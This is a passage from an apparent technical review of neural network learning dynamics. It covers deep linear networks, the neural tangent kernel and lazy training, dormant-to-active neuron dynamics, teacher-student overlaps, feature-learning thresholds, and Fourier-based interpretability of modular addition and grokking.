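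For larger hierarchies, Saxe and colleagues used a simple model of evolution. Each property starts at the root of a family tree and passes down its branches, with a small chance of changing on each one. They calculated the modes of the resulting data and found that broader distinctions always have larger singular values. Under the assumptions of the learning formula, the network therefore learns broader distinctions first. This order also depends on the data, so if a fine distinction affected many more properties than a broad one, the network would learn the fine one first.

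The hidden layer also changes how new knowledge spreads. Suppose we add an output for "has feathers" to the trained network and train only the weights to this output, using only the canary. Without a hidden layer, the canary shares no weights with the other items, so their predictions stay at zero. With a hidden layer, the prediction for each item depends on how much its hidden representation overlaps with the canary's. Once the prediction for the canary reaches 1, it is 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak. If we had trained the new output at 2τ instead, the values would be 0.94 and 0.57. Early in training, a new fact therefore spreads almost equally to all the animals and quite far to the plants. Studies have also found that children's generalisations often become more specific with age.

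### Why a single hidden unit has no fixed meaning

The rotation R cancels out of the equations for a and b and out of the product W2W1, so it affects neither the outputs nor the course of learning. But it determines how the hidden coordinates are spread over the hidden units, and only the random starting weights set R.

One can see the consequences by taking two hidden units that carry the coordinates for "animals against plants" and "canary against salmon" at the end of training, and rotating these coordinates by 45 degrees:

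| | unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 1, rotated | unit 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Salmon | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.03 | −0.97 |
| Oak | −0.66 | 0 | −0.47 | 0.47 |
| Rose | −0.66 | 0 | −0.47 | 0.47 |

Before the rotation, someone inspecting the network would call unit 1 an animal detector. Afterwards, they might say that unit 1 responds mainly to the canary and unit 2 mainly to the salmon. Both networks came from the same data by the same learning rule, and they give the same outputs because the weights leaving the hidden layer rotate too. The distances between the items are also the same. So it makes sense to ask whether this network represents the canary as more similar to the salmon than to the oak, but not what unit 1 stands for.

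This leaves the hidden representations much less freedom than in the linear networks of the first section, where Braun, Grant and Saxe could make them outline an elephant. Doubling a and halving b would still leave the outputs unchanged, but would change a² − b², which stays fixed during training. When the weights start small, the only such alternatives left are rotations and mirror images.

Rumelhart and colleagues could interpret individual units in their family-tree network, and those units had nonlinear activation functions. Such a function acts on each unit separately, so rotating the hidden layer would change the outputs. A linear network has no comparable constraint that ties a distinction to a particular unit.

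### Comparing the theory with simulations

In 2013, Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on a larger hierarchy with 32 items. Each item had its own input pattern and 1,000 output features, drawn from a five-level tree with a 10% chance of a change on each branch. They trained a linear network with 32 hidden units from small random weights, and a similar network whose hidden units used the tanh function, which is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1.

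For the seven plotted modes, both networks showed S-shaped curves in the predicted order and close to the predicted times. The researchers also measured the delay at the halfway point in 100 simulations with different random starts. They attributed the delay to competition between modes that were not aligned at the start and, in the tanh network, to the nonlinearity.

The linear network's result is good evidence that assuming alignment introduces little error when weights start small. The tanh result is weaker support for applying the theory to nonlinear networks in general, because a linear network can already solve this task perfectly and tanh units are nearly linear while their inputs are small. The comparison also tracked only how strongly the network linked each item pattern to its own property pattern, so it would not have shown links between different modes. Saxe and colleagues expected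 the agreement to depend on the problem.

The 2018 paper makes a looser comparison with a more complicated network. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland had trained a nonlinear network with several layers on the properties of plants and animals. A plot of its hidden representations during training shows animals separating from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Saxe and colleagues drew the same kind of plot from their formulas, and the two look very similar. Both plots use multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a page so that their distances match those in the hidden layer as closely as possible. Rotating the hidden representations preserves those distances, so it doesn't affect the plots. However, the two networks learned from different data, and the plots match only in overall shape. The comparison supports the predicted order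 of the splits but does not test their timing.

### Learning before the loss falls

Random starting weights do not match the modes of the data, but a formula for aligned weights still describes them well because they align very early in training. While all weights are tiny, the network's output is almost zero, so the error is almost equal to the data. Each mode's part of the weights then grows roughly in proportion to e^(st/τ), so the strong modes outgrow the weak ones and the weights turn towards the patterns in the data. This can happen before the weights are large enough to affect the loss noticeably. Alexander Atanasov and colleagues called this silent alignment in 2022.

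Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, worked out both stages for very large networks that start from random directions. Alignment takes about the same time however small the starting weights are, but the wait until the loss falls grows with the logarithm of one divided by the starting scale. In simulations with 500 inputs, the network's directions moved close to those of the data while the loss stayed almost flat. Martin and colleagues conclude that "the loss alone is a poor clock for this process". Someone who watched only the loss would miss the period that determines which patterns the network learns.

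They also found that the steps in the loss disappear when there are very many modes with closely spaced strengths. The network still learns the strongest modes first, but the separate drops merge into a smooth decline, so a network can learn in stages even when its loss curve is smooth.

Alignment takes longer when the starting weights are larger. In the exact solutions that Braun and colleagues published in 2022, the network can at first partly link an item pattern to the wrong property pattern. With starting weights of intermediate size, this wrong link grows for a while before training removes it.

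### Unequal layers and noisy gradients

If a and b start out different, the learning curve changes shape. Writing c for the constant a² − b², the equation for a mode becomes

τ du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) (s − u)

With c = 0, this is the logistic equation again. If c is very large, the square root hardly changes during training, and every mode approaches its final strength exponentially at the same rate, as in a network without a hidden layer. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved the cases in between, including those where the initial weights are not aligned with the data, as long as the difference in scale between the layers is the same in every hidden direction.

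The difference in scale also determines which layer comes to reflect the structure of the task. If a² − b² is 10 for every mode of the four-item data, the canary's hidden representation is 4.49 from the salmon's and 4.52 from the oak's, so the hidden layer barely distinguishes animals from plants. If b² − a² is 10 instead, the distances are only 0.45 and 0.62, but their ratio reflects the hierarchy even more clearly than with equal weights. The outputs are the same in both cases. Researchers call training lazy when the hidden representations hardly change, and rich when they change to suit the task.

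The shape of the learning curve is not a reliable way to tell which of these has happened. Braun and colleagues showed that networks with large but balanced weights learn quickly and exponentially, yet end up with the same similarities between hidden representations as networks that start with small weights. Dominé and colleagues proved that a network whose layers differ in scale avoids the saddle point when a task is reversed, which helps it relearn.

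Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random sample of examples at each step. This method, called stochastic gradient descent, makes the steps noisy. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, added this noise to the equations for aligned and balanced weights. In their experiments, networks still learned the modes in order of strength, though usually more slowly than with exact gradients.

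The noise in a mode changes as the network learns that mode. With one hidden layer and desired outputs without errors, the variance of the noise is proportional to u²(s − u)². It is small at the start, largest when the network has learned half of the mode, and zero at the end. Corlouer and colleagues confirmed in simulations of networks with more layers that the noise peaks before the network has fully learned a mode. In principle, the noise could therefore be used to track how far learning has progressed, but measuring it for a single mode requires knowing the modes of the data beforehand.

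All of these extensions still assume that the inputs are whitened, or nearly so. When inputs are correlated, the mode strengths no longer determine the order of learning in advance, and Martin and colleagues point out that the order may depend on the course of training.

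## When do hidden units learn features, and in what order?

Whether training is lazy or rich depends largely on the scale of the starting weights and of the output. Lazy training is the easiest to solve mathematically, but it barely changes the hidden units, so there is almost no representation learning to trace.

### The neural tangent kernel

When gradient descent corrects the output for the canary, it adjusts weights that also affect the output for the salmon. The neural tangent kernel measures how far a correction for one input carries over to another. For each weight w, take the rate at which the output for input x changes with w, and multiply it by the same rate for input x′. The kernel is the sum of these products over all weights:

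K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w)

With very small steps and a single output, training then changes the output for x according to

τ df(x)/dt = Σ K(x, x′) × (y′ − f(x′))

where the sum runs over the training examples x′, and y′ is the desired output for each.

In the three-unit network from "canary" to "can fly", the output is ab and the kernel is a² + b², the factor that made each mode's learning curve S-shaped in the previous section. With weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the kernel is 0.41. Multiplying it by the error of 0.8 and the step size of 0.1 gives a predicted rise in the output of 0.033. The actual rise in the worked step was 0.034, slightly different because the kernel changed during the step.

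Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel stays the same throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. In this limit, it depends only on the architecture and the spread of the starting weights. The result covers networks of any depth with smooth activation functions and a suitable scaling of the weights.

When the kernel stays constant, the learning equation is as simple as that of a network without a hidden layer. The error splits into patterns over the training examples. Each pattern decays exponentially at its own rate, and those the kernel weights most heavily decay fastest. We can therefore calculate the network's output at any time, even for new inputs, without running the training. The output is now linear in the weights, but it can still be a complicated nonlinear function of the input.

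### Why the hidden units barely move

The kernel can also stay constant without infinite width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that this happens in almost any network whose output starts near zero and is then multiplied by a large number α. The term lazy training comes from their paper.

Suppose the output of the three-unit network is α(ab − 1), and both weights start at 1. The output starts at 0 and should reach 1:

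| Output scale α | final value of a and b | rise in hidden activity | rise in the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 41% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.049 | 4.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.5% | 1% |

The output changes by the same amount in every row. A large α magnifies the effect of each weight, so a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the data. Chizat and colleagues proved that over a fixed training time, the distance the weights travel shrinks in proportion to 1/α. (A large α also speeds up training, so they divided the loss by α² to keep the comparison fair.)

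A wide network can train lazily without anyone choosing a large α, because small changes in each hidden unit add up across the layer. Simon and colleagues explain that the outcome depends on how the output is scaled down as the layer gets wider. Dividing the summed output by the square root of the number of hidden units leads to lazy training, whereas dividing it by the number of units makes the weights move further, so the hidden representations change even in an infinitely wide network.

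Simon and colleagues also reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows the difference visually. A teacher network with three hidden units and fixed weights supplies the desired outputs, and a student network with 200 hidden units learns to match them. All the hidden units use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative sums with zero. The inputs have only two coordinates, so each hidden unit's incoming weights can be drawn as a point on a page.

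With an output scale of 0.1, the student's weights grow considerably and cluster around the three directions of the teacher's units. With a scale of 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls.

### What lazy training costs

In another experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained students with 50 hidden units on 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each. Students that started with larger weights made larger errors on new inputs. With the largest starting weights, their error matched that of a linearised network, whose kernel cannot change.

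The researchers then tested two deep networks that classify small photographs. VGG-11 reached a test accuracy of 89.7% with normal training and 61.7% with lazy training, while a ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. The lazy networks also classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, so part of the gap reflects slow optimisation rather than poor features. Even so, both did worse than a method that uses random features and never learns a representation, which reached 84.2%. Lazy training is therefore unlikely to explain why such networks work well.

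*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise notes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. But lazy training may still describe part of current practice. Simon and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, is close to linear in the weights. Lazy and rich training also lie on a continuum, which according to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) arises from the absolute and relative scales of the layers' starting weights.

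### One neuron at a time

In rich training from very small weights, the loss often goes through plateaus and sudden drops, as in linear networks. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe this process in *Alternating Gradient Flows* for networks with one hidden layer, including nonlinear ones. They divide the hidden units, which they call neurons, into two groups. Dormant neurons have weights so small that they contribute almost nothing to the output, while active neurons produce the current output. All neurons start dormant.

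Dormant neurons are too weak to affect one another, so each responds only to the error that the active neurons leave. This remaining error, the desired output minus the actual output for each example, is the residual. How well a neuron's output matches the residual is its utility:

U = average over the examples of (the neuron's output × the residual)

Gradient descent changes a dormant neuron in two ways. It turns the neuron's weights towards a direction with higher utility, and it increases their size q, the square root of the sum of their squares. For a linear or ReLU neuron with one layer of incoming and one of outgoing weights, the size obeys

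τ dq/dt = 2Uq

where U is the utility of a neuron of size 1 pointing in the same direction. Growth is slow at first because q is tiny, but the speed of turning does not depend on q. The neuron therefore has time to find a good direction before it is large enough to affect the output.

A neuron becomes active when its size reaches about 1. If it starts at q₀ and its utility is constant, this happens at

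t = τ ln(1/q₀) / 2U

If the utility U changes during training, the neuron becomes active once the time integral of 2U reaches τ ln(1/q₀). With a squared activation function, the neuron's output depends on the third power of its size, and the wait grows roughly in proportion to 1/q₀ instead of ln(1/q₀).

The first neuron to become active grows quickly, and all active neurons then adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can, which produces the sudden drop. This leaves a new residual, which gives every dormant neuron a new utility, and the next round begins. The dormant neurons start this round with the size and direction they have already reached. An active neuron can also shrink and become dormant again.

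### A round with two dormant neurons

Suppose an animal sees a light and receives one food pellet, then sees the light while hearing a tone and receives two. A network has to predict the number of pellets. The light and the tone each feed a separate linear neuron, with one incoming and one outgoing weight. When its cue is on, each neuron adds the product of its two weights to the prediction.

Both neurons start with a size of 0.001 and with equal incoming and outgoing weights, which is the best direction here. Each neuron's utility is then half the sum of the residuals on the trials in one pass where its cue is on. (The earlier examples also used sums instead of averages.) At the start, the residuals equal the numbers of pellets, so the utility is ½ × (1 + 2) = 1.5 for the light and ½ × 2 = 1 for the tone.

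Since ln(1/0.001) is about 6.91, the light's neuron becomes active at 6.91τ/3, or 2.30τ. By then the tone's neuron has grown from 0.001 to 0.1. On its own, the light can do no better than predict 1.5 pellets every time. This lowers the loss from 2.5 to 0.25 and leaves a residual of −0.5 for the light alone and 0.5 for the pair:

| | contribution of the light | contribution of the tone | loss | utility of the tone |
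|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.30τ | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| From 2.30τ to 6.91τ | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After 6.91τ | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |

The light now accounts for much of what the tone could have predicted, so the tone's utility falls from 1 to 0.25. If it had stayed at 1, the tone would have become active at 3.45τ. Instead, its neuron needs another 4.61τ to grow from 0.1 to 1. After that, the light's contribution drops from 1.5 to 1 and the tone's rises to 1.

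This description treats each rise as instantaneous. In the full equations, the midpoints of the two rises come slightly later, at about 2.5τ and 7τ.

If the animal received one pellet in both cases, the residual would be zero as soon as the light's neuron had settled, and the tone's neuron would stay dormant. The second cue therefore barely shows the temporary rise it showed in the network without a hidden layer.

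### Where the account is proved

The network in this example is a diagonal linear network, in which every input has its own hidden unit. Kunin and colleagues proved that for these networks, their procedure gives the same sequence of jumps as gradient flow in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero. The proof builds on earlier work by Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion and assumes that the inputs contain no exact coincidences of certain kinds. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends Pesme and Flammarion's result to more general diagonal networks, including deep ones, and to a wider range of starting directions.

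In an ordinary linear network, every hidden unit receives every input, and rotating the hidden layer leaves the output unchanged. Kunin and colleagues therefore track directions in the hidden layer instead of single neurons. They conjecture a formula for when the jumps happen and in what order. The formula also covers correlated inputs, and their simulations agree with it well. Martin and colleagues have since proved that very large linear networks move from saddle point to saddle point in this way.

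Nobody has proved that the procedure matches gradient flow for nonlinear networks in general. Kunin and colleagues tested it on a network with squared activation functions that learns modular addition, and it closely approximated when and in what order the network learned its features. They note that loss curves in practice often have no visible steps, and that their account covers only networks with one hidden layer. It also applies only when the starting weights are so small that the neurons become active at clearly different times.

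Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved part of such an order for a nonlinear target. The target, or desired output, is an unknown function of a single direction in the input, and can be written as a constant plus a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. The hidden layer is infinitely wide, the inputs are normally distributed, and the outgoing weights learn 1/ε times faster than the incoming ones.

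When ε is small, the network learns the constant in a time of order ε ln(1/ε) and the linear part in a time of order √ε ln(1/ε). The quadratic part begins to matter only later, at times of order ε^¼. At that stage a small fraction of the neurons grow strongly, while the rest adjust so that the network keeps what it has already learned. Gerbelot and Mourrat found that the parts already learned still affect the dynamics at this stage, so one cannot analyze each stage of learning in this network as if the others were finished. An earlier conjecture about the quadratic stage had left those parts out.

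### A few overlaps instead of thousands of weights

Physicists have another way to follow such networks, which David Saad and Sara Solla used in 1995. A teacher network again supplies the desired outputs, but there are very many inputs and only a few hidden units. The method tracks how closely the units' weights align, rather than every individual weight.

The overlap between student unit i and teacher unit n is

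R = (wᵢ · w*ₙ) / N

where wᵢ and w*ₙ are the two units' lists of incoming weights, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and N is the number of inputs. A second set of overlaps, Q, compares the student's units with one another. A third set, T, does the same for the teacher's units and never changes.

These numbers are sufficient when the inputs are independent and normally distributed, because the sums arriving at the hidden units are then normally distributed too, and the overlaps are their variances and covariances. The average error therefore depends only on the overlaps and the outgoing weights. So does the average change in each overlap, which gives a closed set of differential equations.

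With 784 inputs, four student units and four teacher units, the student has 3,136 incoming weights. If the outgoing weights are fixed, 26 changing numbers are enough to predict its error: 16 overlaps between student and teacher units and 10 among the student units.

The early derivations were not rigorous. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* that a real training run stays close to these equations, and that the deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The proof assumes independent normal inputs, a fresh example at every step, a fixed number of hidden units, and a smooth activation function that levels off at both ends. In their simulations with 784 inputs, a single run agreed very well with the equations.

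The overlaps also explain a long plateau in the error. During the plateau, every student unit has about the same overlap with every teacher unit, so the student has learned what the teacher's units have in common but not how they differ. Then the student's units specialise, each aligning with one teacher unit, and the error drops sharply. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) relates the length of the plateau to how much the overlaps vary at the start. In its example with two teacher units and four student units, two student units come to copy each teacher unit.

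A hidden unit's activation function partly determines whether the unit ends up with a clear meaning. Goldt and colleagues trained student networks with five hidden units on teacher networks with two. The student's units clearly specialised with S-shaped activation functions, but with ReLU every student unit kept some overlap with the teacher's units.

Surplus units can also increase the final error. When the teacher's outputs were noisy and only the incoming weights were trained, the surplus S-shaped units carried no information about the teacher but picked up the noise, and the final error grew with the number of surplus units. When both layers were trained, larger students with S-shaped units did better, apparently because several units averaged out the noise.

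Overlaps with the teacher are ideal for tracing learning because they show which unit has learned what. But they can be measured only when an experimenter has built the teacher. No one has a list of correct hidden units for photographs or text, so there is nothing to compare the student's units with.

### Two ReLU neurons

The full course of training was hard to analyse for ReLU, even with two student units and two teacher units. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) solved much of this case in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*. They assume that the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, that the angle between the teacher's two directions is at most 90 degrees, and that the outgoing weights are fixed at 1. They study gradient flow on the average loss over all possible inputs, which is equivalent to having unlimited data.

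Starting from small weights, both student units first turn towards the bisector, the direction halfway between the teacher's units. This is because small units hardly affect each other, and a single unit matches the teacher's output best along the bisector. In Kunin and colleagues' terms, the bisector has the highest utility. Both units then grow along it until they are close to a saddle point. If the teacher's units are at right angles and have length 1, and both student units started equally large, each student unit has a length of about 0.76 at the saddle point.

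At this stage, the student has two nearly identical units that correspond to neither of the teacher's units, so someone who inspected them might wrongly conclude that the task has a single feature. The small difference between them then grows exponentially, and each unit moves towards a different teacher direction. If the two had started exactly equal, they would have received the same gradient at every step and never separated.

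Li and colleagues proved that the student ends up matching the teacher exactly from almost every starting point. As long as neither student unit has zero weights, any point where training could stop is either a saddle point or the correct solution. For suitable starting weights, they also derived how long the student units take to leave the bisector. The units take longer when their initial difference along the line separating the teacher's units is smaller.

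In their experiments, the time to leave the bisector grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of inputs, because a random start in a larger space puts less of the difference in the direction that matters. The time from there to the correct solution hardly changed.

### When there is too little data to find a feature

With limited data, a network may never find some features. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) study targets that depend on only a few directions in the input and divide these directions into easy and hard ones.

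A direction is easy if the desired output indicates, on average, whether the input's position along it is positive or negative. If the output is the square of the input's position along some direction, then positions of 2 and −2 both give 4. The average position for any given output is therefore zero, and the direction is hard. If the output depends on two directions and stays the same when they are swapped, their sum is usually easy and their difference is hard. This matches the two ReLU neurons, which first learn the bisector and separate only later.

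Earlier work had shown that networks can partly learn easy directions within a fixed number of training steps, as long as the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Montanari and Wang proved that networks cannot learn hard directions in this phase. Whether they can learn them afterwards depends on the curvature of the loss. When the number of examples per input is above a threshold, but not below it, the loss curves downwards along a direction related to the hard feature, which lets gradient descent escape the saddle point.

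For a single neuron learning the squared target, the calculated threshold is about 6.0 examples per input, or some 6,000 examples for 1,000 inputs. The best known method for the problem needs only 0.5 examples per input. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs, training began to succeed close to the predicted threshold. Starting from carefully chosen weights instead of random ones reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about five. The threshold therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

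The theory also accounts for grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. In a run with 5,000 inputs and 17.5 examples per input, the training loss fell first, while the test loss stayed near its starting value and the neuron remained badly aligned with the target. Later the neuron turned towards the target, and the gap between the two losses closed. Closer to the threshold, the downward curvature is weaker and the delay is longer.

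These results need independent normal inputs with equal variance, a smooth activation function, and fixed outgoing weights. Montanari and Wang proved how the curvature behaves after any fixed number of steps. Their simulations support the hypothesis that this curvature determines whether the network later finds the feature.

### The feature ODE

Real inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, propose a small set of equations for learning from such inputs. An ODE is an ordinary differential equation, and an MLP is a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They replace the hidden units' separate activation functions with a single operation that forms all products of the hidden coordinates. For simple targets, only a few numbers then change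 during training.

If the target is proportional to a single input, the loss in their equations is

L = ½(1 − cab)²

where a is the strength of that input's connection to the hidden layer, b is the strength of the connection to the output, and c depends on the activation function and the input's variance. Apart from c, this is the three-unit network again. For a target based on the square of one input, the loss is ½(1 − ca²b)². For the product of two different inputs, it is ½(1 − ca₁a₂b)², with a separate strength for each.

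Since c is smaller for inputs with less variance, the network takes longer to learn from them. The equations also predict that a network learns the square of an input √2 times faster than the product of two inputs with the same variance, because a single strength a appears twice in the square and gets a larger gradient. Experiments with real networks confirmed this ratio. For a target such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, the loss dropped three times in both the equations and the networks, at roughly the same times.

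Turnbull and colleagues assume that the inputs are normally distributed, that no single input accounts for a large share of the total variance, and that the targets are made of a few simple terms. They did not derive their equations rigorously from the original network, and they describe the agreement as surprising.

The equations also treat all hidden units as interchangeable, so they cannot predict which unit learns what. In one experiment on the target z₁ + z₁z₂, the real network's units clearly specialised, yet the equations still predicted its loss well. The predictions were less accurate for other targets, where specialisation affected learning more.

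## Can a small trained network be explained completely?

In many of the experiments in the previous section, the student network learned from a teacher whose hidden units the researchers had built themselves. A trained network's solution is harder to explain when there is no known solution to compare it with. Much of the work on this harder problem uses modular addition, a task that takes one line to state and that small networks can learn perfectly.

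In modular addition, numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again at 0. The hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. The network usually has one input unit for each value of the first number, one for each value of the second, and one output unit for each possible answer. The output with the highest score is the network's answer. The units' labels are as clear as "canary" and "can fly", but nothing in the inputs indicates that 3 comes between 2 and 4.

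### Addition on a circle

Suppose p = 5 and the task is 3 + 4. The ordinary sum is 7, so the answer modulo 5 is 2. If the numbers 0 to 4 sit 72 degrees apart around a circle, starting at 0 degrees, then 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288 degrees. Adding the angles gives 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2.

A network can do the same with the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of the points on the circle. For two angles A and B,

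cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 3, the cosine and sine are −0.81 and −0.59, and for 4 they are 0.31 and −0.95. The formulas give −0.81 and 0.59, which are the cosine and sine for 2.

Each possible answer c, at angle C, then gets the score cos(A + B − C), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. This score equals cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. Since cos C and sin C are fixed numbers, they can serve as the weights to the output for c.

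The numbers could also be 144 degrees apart, so that they go round the circle twice. The number of turns is called the frequency. For 3 + 4, the scores are:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correct answer leads by 0.69 with one frequency and by 2.5 with both. Higher frequencies would only repeat these two in mirror image. In general, an odd p has (p − 1)/2 different frequencies. Researchers call these cosines and sines Fourier features because a Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a pattern contains.

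### Weights written down by hand

The formulas multiply a cosine of one input by a cosine of the other, but a hidden unit only adds up its inputs. A squared activation function solves this problem, because (cos A + cos B)² contains the product 2 cos A cos B. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used this to write down all the weights of a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has a frequency k and the following weights:

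- from the first number n: cos(2πkn/p + φ₁)
- from the second number m: cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)
- to the answer q: cos(2πkq/p + φ₃)

The phases φ shift each wave along the circle. Gromov chose them at random, except that φ₁ + φ₂ had to equal φ₃.

No single hidden unit computes the sum. With p = 5, frequency 1 and all phases at zero, a unit's activity is 0.25 for 3 + 4, 0.38 for 1 + 1 and 0.04 for 0 + 2, although the answer is 2 in all three cases. Besides a part that depends on the sum, the square contains parts that depend on the difference between the two numbers, or on one number alone. When many units share a frequency but have different phases, these unwanted parts largely cancel, while the part that depends on the sum adds up because the condition on the phases aligns it across all units. The handwritten network therefore becomes more accurate as its hidden layer gets wider.

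Gromov also trained networks of this design from random weights. Their weights became waves too, with phases that nearly satisfied the same condition. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer hidden units than the handwritten weights needed, because training can adjust the phases to cancel the unwanted parts better than random phases do.

Gromov concluded that this established "complete interpretability" of the learned representations. That is nearly true for modular addition, though the trained weights still contained some noise. But the formula does not show which tasks such a network can learn. Gromov's networks learned n² + m² perfectly, but on n³ + nm² + m they never got more than 1% of new cases right, even after training on 90% of all pairs. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later extended the handwritten weights to multiplication and to sums of many numbers, and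 proposed, as a hypothesis, a rule for which formulas are learnable.

### Why training finds waves

Other weights would also solve the task. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) constructed a network that answers every sum correctly without limiting its hidden units to a few frequencies. They compared margins to explain why training does not produce such a network. A network's margin is the smallest lead, across all inputs, of the correct answer's score over the highest wrong answer's score. Larger weights automatically increase the margin, so they held the total size of the weights fixed in the comparison.

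They proved that in every network with the largest possible margin, each hidden unit uses a single frequency, its phases satisfy Gromov's condition, and every frequency occurs in at least one unit. The proof assumes a squared activation function, training data containing all pairs, a particular measure of weight size, and at least 4(p − 1) hidden units (16 for p = 5).

A hidden unit has a single frequency because splitting its weights between several would reduce its contribution to the average margin. For each frequency, that contribution is the product of three strengths, one for each of the unit's three sets of weights. The squares of these strengths, added across all frequencies, have a fixed total. Suppose the product is 1 when a unit has only one frequency. Splitting the weights evenly between two frequencies divides every strength by √2, so each product falls to 0.35 and the two add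 up to only 0.71.

This theorem describes the best end point but does not prove that training reaches it. In experiments, networks that matched the assumptions came very close to it, and their hidden units used almost exactly one frequency. In ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty on large weights, a typical unit had about 90% of its power in one frequency.

The same product of three strengths appears in the utility that Kunin and colleagues use to predict when a dormant neuron becomes active. They represented each number by a shifted copy of a fixed pattern across the inputs, instead of switching on a single input. The pattern contains different amounts of different frequencies, and these amounts are its coefficients. The highest utility a neuron can reach at a given frequency grows with the cube of that frequency's coefficient. If the coefficient is half as large, the estimated minimum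 wait before a neuron of the same starting size becomes active is eight times as long.

The example used p = 20, 18 hidden units, and a pattern with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5 for frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The network learned the three frequencies in that order, as predicted. With the usual coding, where a single input is on, all coefficients are equal, so their size cannot determine the order.

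The random starting weights then determine the outcome. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU units on p = 23. Each unit ended up with one frequency, and together the units covered all 11. For squared activations and small starting weights, they proved that the frequencies compete within each unit. The frequency that wins starts out strong and with phases close to Gromov's condition.

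Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trace the waves to the data. The statistics that drive learning in this task amount to shifts around the circle, and shifting a wave does not change its frequency. The frequencies therefore develop almost independently, like the modes of the four living things. But this result depends on having enough hidden units. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone does not always settle on one frequency.

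### Reading the algorithm from a trained transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out a small transformer's algorithm from its trained weights. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, turns each input into a list of learned numbers called an embedding. A mechanism called attention then mixes the lists from different positions in proportions that depend on the inputs. In this network, attention was followed by a layer of 512 ReLU units. The network counts as deep under the definition used here because the embeddings and attention also produce learned intermediate activity.

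With p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon fitted these pairs. In another example of grokking, its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. At frequency 14, a wrong answer eight places from the correct one scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

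A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. This is a very compact description of about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of two inputs and a possible answer. The researchers also tested this description by ablation, which means removing or replacing parts of the network's activity. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except those five reduced its loss by 70%.

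The account of individual hidden units was less complete. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the unit's activity. Replacing the activity of these units with their formulas, while leaving the other 79 unchanged, increased the loss by only 3%. Four more networks trained from different random starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between networks.

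### Following the hidden part of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed.

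| Passes through the data | restricted loss | excluded loss | loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

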